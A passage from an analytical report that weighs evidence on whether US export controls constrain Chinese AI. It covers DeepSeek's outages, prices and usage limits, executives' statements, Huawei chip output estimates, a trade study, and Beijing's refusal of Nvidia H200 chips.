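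A shortage at one company also doesn't prove a shortage in the country. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, who expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in a competition for scarce chips because they invested early in data centers, while start-ups such as Moonshot would have to rent from them. Moonshot might therefore close its sign-up page while a larger company has spare servers.

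K3 also shows why a company can have an excellent model and still be unable to serve it. Training ends, but the computing needed to answer users grows with each new customer. A good model attracts more customers, which makes the shortage worse. Rationing is therefore more likely after a technical success, and an analyst who takes it as a sign that Chinese models are falling behind could have it backward.

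### Outages, prices and limits at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's outages are harder to interpret. Its chatbot failed for 7 hours and 13 minutes on March 30, 2026, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) noted that the company gave no reason. The chat page had never had a major outage longer than two hours, according to Republic World's *Here's Why DeepSeek Chatbot Faced Its Longest Ever Outage* (2026). However, the separate service for software developers had failed for whole days in January 2025, when DeepSeek first became famous.

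Another failure, on July 22, lasted about four hours. Two weeks later, DeepSeek blamed the year's interruptions on a mismatch between the supply of computing power and demand for it, and on a lack of resilience in its own systems (Xu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*). The admission about its own systems is fairly credible, because a company looking for an excuse would have mentioned only the first cause. But with two causes, nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many hours of interruption better engineering would have prevented. Asia Society nevertheless treats the company's "steady drumbeat" of service problems as a telltale sign of too few chips.

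Prices are an even weaker guide to shortages. The table shows DeepSeek's 2026 prices for its strongest model, V4-Pro, in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text that the system has recently processed and can reuse with little computation.

| Period | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 24 | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| After a 75% cut, made permanent in May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
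| From mid-August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| From mid-August, other hours | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The August price increase made headlines as up to 1,100%, the figure in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), but only cached input rose that much. Peak-hour output became 4.5 times as expensive as before, which was only 12.5% above its launch price. Off-peak output cost 44% less than at launch.

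Digital Pakistan, citing a Reuters report, says DeepSeek blamed the high launch price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and predicted that it would fall sharply once Huawei delivered new systems in the second half of the year. Instead, the price fell within weeks and rose in the second half. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) noted that the company did not say whether better chip supply explained the cut. Anyone who used the price to measure the shortage would have concluded in May that it was nearly over, two months before the July outage.

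Other motives fit the August rise about as well. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, described Chinese developers as moving away from price wars to seek sustainable returns. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also told investors in May that the company set its prices to recover the market cost of a batch of equipment in ten months. Under this rule, if the price of a server doubles, so does the price of the model, even when the company can buy every server it wants.

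If customers spread their use evenly over the day, the average output price rose nearly threefold, from 6 yuan to 17.4. The gray-market price of a B300 server in China about doubled between April and September, so more expensive hardware could explain much of the increase but probably not all of it. Part of the higher hardware cost came from a worldwide rise in memory prices.

Liang also said that doubling the price would hardly change how many tokens customers used. If he was right, DeepSeek could not have expected the increase to free many chips. The difference between peak and off-peak prices is better evidence of strain, since its obvious purpose is to move work to hours when servers are idle. DeepSeek (2026) told developers that the cheaper hours would let them schedule their work more flexibly. But companies can have reasons to price this way without export controls, as electricity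 companies do.

In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting free users. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* describes users who received a notice about busy servers and a daily limit after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and closed long conversations that had been inactive for a week. An industry insider told Yicai that the company might have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat.

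These limits are weaker evidence than Zhipu's cap because turning away free users saves DeepSeek money and loses it no sales. They could also be preparation for a paid plan, since a developer had already found code for managing quotas on DeepSeek's website. The remote-access rule can't have caused them unless DeepSeek knew of it early. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday, November 15, and BIS announced the rule the next day.

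### What executives say, and to whom

Chinese executives often talk about a chip shortage, but what they say depends on their audience. When DeepSeek's Liang complained in 2024 that chip bans, not money, were his problem, he had no outside shareholders to satisfy. The Information reports that he funded the company entirely from his personal wealth until the spring of 2026.

That had changed by the time he met investors behind closed doors on May 20, 2026. A transcript of the meeting spread online in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed its contents with institutions that had invested in the company. 虎嗅网 published the text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that DeepSeek had not confirmed it, that software had transcribed the recording, and that some numbers could be wrong.

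According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, which would be about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang thought his company was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. He even attributed the talent gap to chips, because researchers with less computing power run fewer experiments and learn less.

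Liang had reasons to exaggerate the shortage. DeepSeek was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and he would benefit if investors believed that hardware was all he lacked. A shortage also gives a company an excuse for falling behind, and a company that wants subsidies or a share of state-owned computing power has to appear to need them. Sinocism (2026) lists a national AI fund among the investors.

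Liang also had reasons to play the shortage down. Investors might hesitate to fund a company that can't get chips at any price, and officials who want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips don't like to hear that those chips are inadequate. Liang reportedly said the problem with Chinese chips was output, not quality, which is the explanation such officials would find most agreeable.

He was probably not trying to influence Washington, because the meeting was private. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round within days of the leak. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the company did not welcome the attention. Investors who put in billions can also usually ask to see an inventory, so his count of chips deserves more trust than his explanation of what DeepSeek would have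 done with more of them.

Public estimates can be much more optimistic. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen reported the view that China was only "100 days behind" in model capability, though it still lagged in computing power. Liang's private figure is about four to five times as long, but the two are not strictly comparable because he was talking about DeepSeek, not the best Chinese model at the time.

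Executives who hope for looser rules and read American policy papers have another reason to keep quiet in public, because they will know that admitting shortages can lead to tighter restrictions. Asia Society's commentary cites Chinese executives' complaints about computing power and concludes that the right response is "to tighten the pressure".

Listed companies have less freedom to say what suits them, and bad news about computing power can lower their share price. On November 18, 2026, two days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing power could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centers.

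Both men were forecasting, though, and executives find it more comfortable to blame Washington than management. By saying "everyone," Lau also reassured shareholders that competitors would suffer equally. Later reports have made the forecast sound more certain. By November 27, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* said that Tencent *would* delay its next model, whereas Kok and colleagues had written that development *could* take longer. An analyst who relies on the later version will overestimate how much Tencent committed to.

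### American companies ration too

American AI companies also run short of chips, although no export rule limits how many they may buy. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period, and that Chinese developers had done the same. Amazon and Microsoft also raised prices. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, high-bandwidth memory had become more than six times as expensive in half a year.

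Rationing by Chinese companies is therefore only weak evidence that the controls work. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the controls work, and that Chinese companies would ration with a probability of 0.9 if the controls work and 0.2 if they don't. Seeing the companies ration would raise her estimate to 82%. But American companies ration without any controls, so 0.2 is far too low. If she changes it to 0.7, her estimate rises only to 56%.

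A company rations when demand exceeds what its chips can handle, whether it has 20,000 chips or 400,000, so rationing at both Chinese and American companies doesn't show that they are equally short. It is more useful to compare how each group changes after a new rule, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The change among American companies stands in for what would have happened to Chinese companies without the rule, and any extra deterioration in China is the rule's estimated effect.

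Models with downloadable weights are especially suitable because companies in several countries run the same model on different chips. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* compares eight providers of the August version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own service averaged 21.8 minutes per test task, while DigitalOcean, an American company, averaged 12.1.

The gap between those two times alone is not evidence of a chip shortage. Nebius, a Dutch company that can buy the best Nvidia chips, needed 20.9 minutes. DeepSeek was also the cheapest of the eight, at $1.77 per task against $2.20 at DigitalOcean. A provider can save money by making each chip handle more users at once, which slows every answer.

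Suppose these times had been measured just before a new rule, and that three months later DeepSeek needed 30 minutes and DigitalOcean 14. DeepSeek's time would have risen by 38% and DigitalOcean's by 16%. Dividing 1.38 by 1.16 gives 1.19, so DeepSeek would be about 19% slower than if it had followed the American trend. An analyst could do the same with prices, hours of outage from the companies' status pages, or weeks of closed sign-ups. Companies don't disclose the most informative number, which is how many customers they refuse.

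The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, and chip restrictions can bias the comparison in either direction. When sellers offered B300s meant for Chinese customers to other buyers in November, they may have eased the shortage outside China, which would make the Chinese companies look worse by comparison. Foreign customers whom Moonshot turns away may go to American companies and lengthen the queues there, which would hide some of the effect. New models cause the most trouble, because if DeepSeek released a popular model in the same month as the rule, its service would slow down even if the rule had no effect. The analyst therefore needs several companies in each group and several months of data from both before and after the rule.

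Even a good comparison measures only the added effect of the latest rule. Chinese companies had already spent four years under controls, so the baseline would include any harm those controls had done.

### Efficient models

Companies short of chips can also try to get more out of each one. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek's V4 models need 73% less computation per token than their predecessor, V3.2, and 90% less memory to store a conversation in progress. The reduction in computation could in principle let the same chips process 3.7 times as many tokens.

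In *From Chips to LLMs*, Kumar and Sahu regard such designs as a response to the controls. They say that Chinese developers, denied easy access to Nvidia's chips, worked on efficiency instead of waiting for better hardware. One of their examples is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of a model work on each query. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them at a time. Yet Google researchers had built very large models of this type before the first controls in 2022, which supports RAND's view that scarcity is not needed to explain efficiency. DeepSeek (2026) advertised V4 as "cost-effective", which appeals to customers whether or not chips are scarce.

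Efficiency gains don't show that the shortage is over, either. Some Chinese developers' usage grew sixfold early in 2026. A company with that growth still needs 1.6 times as many chips even if it processes 3.7 times as many tokens per chip. Efficiency can also increase usage, because lower prices encourage customers to ask for more answers.

Work that makes sense only on restricted hardware is stronger evidence. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) explains how engineers tuned V4-Pro for Nvidia's weakened H20. They made one configuration for quick answers and another for large numbers of users, and rebalanced calculation and communication among chips. Few engineers would take this trouble if they could buy the full-strength version, so the tuning is good evidence that the controls have changed what Chinese companies run and how their engineers spend their time. It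 does not show how much slower the service is than it would be on better chips.

Liang's remarks to investors are some evidence of what DeepSeek would have done without the shortage. He said he believed that larger models work better and that a lack of computing power had kept DeepSeek from finding out where the improvement ends. If he meant it, DeepSeek would have used more chips to build a bigger model as well as a more efficient one, and V4's efficiency has made up for only part of the shortage.

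## Reading the switch to Chinese chips and the refusal of American ones

A Chinese company may buy a Huawei chip because it can't get an Nvidia one, because officials have told it to buy Chinese, or because it considers the Huawei chip a better deal. Only the first kind of purchase is direct evidence that American restrictions are having an effect. Beijing's refusals of American chips are just as ambiguous, because a government can turn down chips that its own companies badly want.

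### Forced, ordered or chosen

If the American restriction forces a company to switch to Chinese chips, the company loses whatever advantage the American chip had, and the restriction is the cause. If Chinese officials order the switch, the company loses just as much, but Beijing is the immediate cause. If the company prefers the Chinese chip, it loses nothing, and lifting the restriction would change little. The evidence should look different in each case.

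| | Forced by American rules | Ordered by Beijing | Freely chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After an American rule | After a Chinese directive | After a better or cheaper Chinese chip appears |
| Who switches first | Companies that lost their supply | State-owned companies | Companies whose work suits Chinese chips |
| If Nvidia chips become available | Company buys them | Company buys them if officials allow it | Company keeps buying Chinese |
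| Total computing power | Below plan | Below plan | As planned |

The 2027 budgets of China's largest internet companies mostly fit the first column. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says all three began moving money to Chinese chips after the November rule on remote access. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of that budget if it lost access altogether. Sources also expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent's total spending to fall. A company that switched because Chinese chips were better value would have little reason to buy less overall.

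These are still intentions, described by four anonymous people. The companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they decide how much to switch. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, ByteDance on its own designs, and Tencent perhaps on Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips even though no ban forces them to, so some of this spending would probably have happened anyway.

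A single decision can also have mixed motives. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, May 2026) reported that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget both to reduce geopolitical risk, a precaution against future American rules, and to obey Beijing's call. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the spending is due to each motive.

The most useful test is what companies order when they are allowed to buy from Nvidia. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful and comply with American rules, at a combined sticker price above $35 billion. Companies that were content with Chinese chips would not do this. But the orders don't prove that Chinese chips are worse, since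 the companies may be unable to get enough of them.

When restrictions raise the price of American chips, a forced switch to Chinese ones can look like a free choice. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit calculations, so at those prices it gives 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. But a smuggled eight-chip B300 server cost $3 million in December, or $375,000 per chip. At that price, the Huawei chip gives almost three times as much calculation per dollar, or somewhat less after adding the cost of Huawei's server. A manager in Shenzhen could truthfully say that he chose Huawei for value, even though he would have chosen Nvidia at the American price.

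### Slower chips now or self-reliance sooner

Beijing has long pursued self-reliance. It set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 program a year later. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding since then at about $150 billion. Both sides of the debate accept this history but disagree about what the controls added.

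Asia Society argues that the controls made Chinese companies use inferior chips just as AI was growing fastest, and did not create Beijing's ambition. It cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than the equivalent at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and that its yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the first figure is the cost of processing a wafer, the disc from which chips are cut, each working chip costs more than four times as much (1.45 × 3 = 4.35). If it already accounts for failed chips, each working chip costs only 40% to 50% more. Either way, Chinese buyers or taxpayers pay the difference, and on this view the controls succeed whenever they force a company to buy Chinese chips.

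The opposing argument is that the controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers. According to CSIS, Beijing pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since they could no longer count on foreign supply. A chipmaker needs customers who report faults and order again, and subsidies alone had not produced them. Chinese firms supplied 10% to 15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, similarly argued in July 2025 that the controls had sped up Chinese innovation and offered at best a temporary head start.

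China's push for self-reliance began before the AI chip rules, which complicates this argument. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says that self-sufficiency became a national security priority after 2018, when Washington restricted the telecom company ZTE and then Huawei. By May 2021, more than 800 employees at the memory maker YMTC had reportedly been working full time for two years to remove American suppliers. This supports the idea that restrictions speed up self-reliance, but an analyst who looks only at events since October 2022 will mistake a reaction to earlier restrictions for a reaction to the AI chip rules.

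Market shares can mislead too. Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Suppose a country buys 800 foreign chips and 200 domestic ones, and a restriction cuts the foreign chips to 200. The domestic share rises from 20% to 50%, even though local factories make no more chips than before and the country gets 60% fewer chips overall.

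Huawei's phone business provides evidence for both sides. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, but after losing access to advanced chips, it hoped to sell only 30 million in 2023. Later that year, when Huawei had a new processor from SMIC, industry analysts said it expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. The restrictions severely damaged the business for years, and Huawei responded by building a supply chain that was harder to cut off.

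Both readings can be right about the same country in different years. A hypothetical country imports 90 units of computing power a year and produces 10. Without a restriction, its imports stay flat and its domestic output grows 30% a year. With a restriction, imports end and domestic output grows 80% a year. The restricted country adds less computing power than it otherwise would have in each of the first five years, and more from the sixth. If the restriction raises growth only to 50%, the country doesn't catch up until the eighth year, or later if imports would also have grown. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much faster Chinese output grows because of the controls, which nobody has measured, and about which years matter most for AI.

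### What counts as evidence of progress

Announced funds and targets are weak evidence because governments and companies would announce them whether or not they could deliver. Made in China 2025 aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, and CSIS puts the actual figure at about 30%. The chip designer Cambricon set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that to reach it, the company needs scarce HBM and must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

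Launch events are also weak evidence, partly because companies and officials stage them for an audience. Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023 while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, and state media declared that sanctions had failed. The phone was better evidence than the editorials because anyone could buy one and examine the SMIC processor inside. But examining the phone couldn't reveal how many faulty processors SMIC had thrown away. SMIC had also been developing the manufacturing process since at least early 2020, before the October 2022 rules.

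At its September 2026 event, Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Huawei didn't say how many chips a supernode holds or who the customers were. A thousand supernodes would contain 384,000 chips if each held 384, like a system Huawei introduced in 2025, but only 64,000 if each held 64. Huawei's admission at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand, reported in Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), is more useful. Sellers have a reason to say they have sold out, but the admission is more credible because Huawei had also raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and told customers that components were scarce.

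Production estimates are better evidence, especially when they trace the parts. Epoch AI's median estimates are below, with computing power in H100-equivalents.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, although it makes a quarter as many chips. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is four times the 200,000 chips that the American government had predicted. One possible reason is that Epoch AI counts chips containing foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

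Those parts also affect what the growth in output means. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 total by the memory each chip would use:

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips would depend on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Only 16% would have Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Part of the near doubling of Huawei's production therefore comes from using up supplies that the controls make hard to replace.

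SMIC seems to be less of an obstacle. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough that it would no longer limit Huawei's production. But JP Morgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. So any extra chips Huawei delivers before about July 2027 can't come from wafers that SMIC started in response to the November 2026 rule.

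Whether companies use Chinese chips to train models or to run them is also informative. Running a finished model is easier to divide among weaker chips than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Chinese hardware. Kumar and Sahu report that DeepSeek worked with Huawei on this before the launch and that eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products on launch day. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still largely train on Nvidia chips. If Chinese chips were as good as Nvidia's for both purposes, companies would have little reason to divide the work this way.

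For serving, the switch may be partly a free choice. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same memory speed per dollar. If Huawei's price increase came on top of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT would offer less per dollar than the B300. Nvidia also has better software.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) shows how much engineering time the switch can take. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model on 16 of Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips. One graded the answers of other AI models, and the other interpreted images. Getting both to work took twelve changes to Huawei's software, and Yu had to turn off several features meant to speed up the system because they caused errors. Under heavy load, hardware faults sometimes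 stopped the service entirely. In the end, the image model scored at least as well as a reference version on two standard tests, so the chips could do the job. Yu had no matching Nvidia system for comparison and used an unusual model, and a large company with help from Huawei's engineers may have less trouble.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also provides some evidence on training. It describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Huawei system, adjusting all of their parameters. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing power than creating one. This is more than serving a model, but it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model from scratch.

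The best evidence that Huawei's chips are good would be a repeat order from a company that is free to buy Nvidia's, but few Chinese companies are. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production for 2026. On paper, the chips would have about four times the computing power that DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors the company had in May. Even if they arrive, DeepSeek may have ordered them because it couldn't get anything better. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. A second order at full price from a buyer there would be more convincing, provided the buyer could have bought Nvidia chips.

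### The European Commission's study of trade

Trade statistics can show whether restrictions made Chinese buyers change suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research center, examines four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and equipment from the United States and six other exporters.

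They used a triple difference, which extends the difference-in-differences method. Suppose American sales of controlled products to China fall from $100 million to $60 million, while sales of uncontrolled products fall from $100 million to $80 million. The controlled products did 25% worse than the uncontrolled ones (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75). But if controlled products did 10% better than uncontrolled ones in the rest of the world, they would be expected to do the same in China without the controls. Dividing 0.75 by 1.1 gives 0.68, so the estimated effect of the controls is a 32% drop.

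| Exporter | Effect on chip exports to China | Effect on equipment exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% | No clear change |
| Six other exporters together | No clear change | +66% |
| European Union | No clear change | +139% |
| Japan | −16% | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |

Sales of equipment from the six other exporters rose by about $11.45 billion a year. The increase became much stronger after about eight months, and was 28% after the October 2022 rules and 74% after those of November 2023. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that acting alone had reduced American chip sellers' sales and helped foreign equipment makers.

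The equipment result is probably real, but its size is uncertain. China was spending heavily on new chip factories at the time, and the method can't fully separate that demand from the effect of the controls. When the researchers allowed for changes in demand across broader product groups, their estimate fell from 66% to about 37%. They also think that Chinese firms bought early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls. If so, some of the purchases were stockpiling, and sales could fall sharply later.

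The chip result reveals little about AI chips. Customs categories group Nvidia's best products with ordinary processors, most of which Washington never restricted. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would have caused the same drop in American chip exports, whereas Chinese buyers now pay several times the American price for a B300. The 22% figure also has weak statistical support, although a second method gave a more certain drop of 36%.

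China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to factories planned long before. They found no large or lasting decline that they could blame on the controls. But their data don't separate the most advanced chips from the rest, so total output could have grown while output of the most advanced chips stayed small. Their export data also end before the December 2024 rules on HBM and equipment.

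### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing refused

In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed its three-month-old ban on the H20. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence view that Huawei's planned 2026 production increase could ease a chip bottleneck at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. So officials were discouraging H20 purchases while large Chinese companies were short of chips.

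The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. In January 2026, as Washington moved to allow sales, Beijing told customs agents to block the chip and companies not to buy it unless necessary. Kumar and Sahu report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in April that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the central government would not let companies buy them. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing would let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

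Four explanations are common, and they predict different behavior.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Confidence in Chinese chips | Companies don't ask for Nvidia chips, so officials need neither bans nor exceptions |
| Bargaining with Washington | Beijing relents when it gets something in return |
| Security fears | The strictest limits apply to government and military users, and to older Nvidia chips as well as new ones |
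| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Officials limit quantities, and make exceptions where Chinese chips are weakest |

Confidence in Chinese chips is the explanation that fits the refusal worst. Chinese companies kept asking for the H200, and officials who thought domestic chips were good enough would not need to forbid American ones. Officials may be confident about the chips China will have in 2030, but that has little bearing on whether the controls hurt now.

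Security fears could explain the warning against using the H20 for government work, and they have some basis, since a bill in Congress would require exported chips to confirm their location. But they don't explain why officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy the H200 for training, their most valuable work. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research also acquired H200s. This one purchase may only reflect a buyer ignoring the policy, but if officials mainly feared sabotage, the university should have been among the last to get the chip.

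Bargaining is harder to rule out as a motive. Washington opened H200 sales after trade talks, and a government that shows no interest in a concession avoids having to give something in return. Beijing may also have hoped to be offered a better chip. But the analysts Feng cites explain the July exception as a way to ease a shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers caught up, not as a response to an American offer.

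Protection accounts for the details best. According to The Information, as relayed by AsiaOne, officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running models. They allowed Nvidia chips where Huawei was weakest and reserved for Huawei the part of the market where it could compete. Suppose an analyst starts by considering the four explanations equally likely, and gives this pattern a probability of 0.05 under confidence, 0.2 under bargaining, 0.1 under security fears and 0.5 under protection. Protection then rises from 25% to 59%, while bargaining falls to 24%, security fears to 12% and confidence to 6%. In reality, officials can have several motives at once, and different ministries may have different ones.

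The RTX Pro 5500 orders are another test of whether Beijing is refusing American chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. These cards would compete with Chinese chips used to run models, so if protection is the motive, Beijing will block or cap them. If officials let in all 3 million, that explanation will look much weaker.

### The state's message and the buyers' need

Deliveries of the H200 have been small. On July 14, the American export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). James reported that when deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China,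 ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by AsiaOne, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips would have more than two thirds as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter to October 25 equals only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Both figures can be right only if Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or if many of them came through other channels.

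Meanwhile, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers at that price evidently don't share the official view that Chinese companies can do without the chip. They could buy Huawei's products, at least in limited numbers, but pay a large premium for a chip that Beijing discourages. Their purchases are better evidence of what companies need today than the official refusal, which is evidence of what the leadership wants the industry to become.

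China's refusal of American chips is almost no evidence of whether American controls are hurting it. If the controls were hurting badly, Beijing would be more tempted to accept any chips it was offered, but it would also have a stronger reason to stop depending on a supplier that can cut it off. Because these effects oppose each other, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. American officials who cite the refusal as proof that selling chips is harmless, and Chinese commentators who cite it as proof that the controls have failed, are both reading too much into it.

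The H200's price also reflects a different barrier from the B300's. Washington allows H200 sales to China under conditions, so much of the chip's price on the mainland is due to Beijing's freeze, along with American limits on volume and, more recently, Nvidia's halt in shipments.

How to divide the blame between Washington and Beijing depends on why Beijing refuses American chips. Suppose a company would have 100 units of computing power without any restrictions, 60 under the American rules alone, and 40 once Beijing also blocks the H200. The American rules account for at least 40 of the 60 lost units. If Beijing would have shut out foreign chips anyway, as part of the drive it began in 2014, Beijing is responsible for the other 20. If it refuses the H200 only because earlier American bans led it to stop relying on Nvidia, the company would have had all 100 units without those bans, and the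 controls caused the full loss of 60.

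## Reading protests, bargaining demands and retaliation

Beijing turns down some American chips that its own companies want, yet for years it also pressed Washington to loosen the export controls. People often take this pressure as proof that the controls hurt, reasoning that a government would not lobby against harmless rules. In August 2025, UnHerd wrote that Beijing's hard lobbying against the controls "is itself evidence that they have hurt". The same article argued that the controls had achieved much less than people in Washington believed, so even someone who accepts the argument about lobbying may doubt that the controls hold back Chinese AI.

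### Does lobbying prove harm?

The argument has four premises:

1. Beijing lobbies Washington to lift the controls.
2. Lobbying costs Beijing something, such as goodwill or a concession on another issue.
3. A government pays that cost only to remove something that is harming it.
4. The harm is the kind Washington intended, so Chinese AI developers have less computing power, higher costs or longer delays.

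The first premise was true in the summer of 2025 but less clearly true a year later. The second is true of only some lobbying. Beijing risks little by asking for relief if it expects to give nothing in return, and FDD, which defends the controls, predicts that Beijing would "pocket" any relaxation. If so, Beijing would ask for relief even from a rule that barely affected it.

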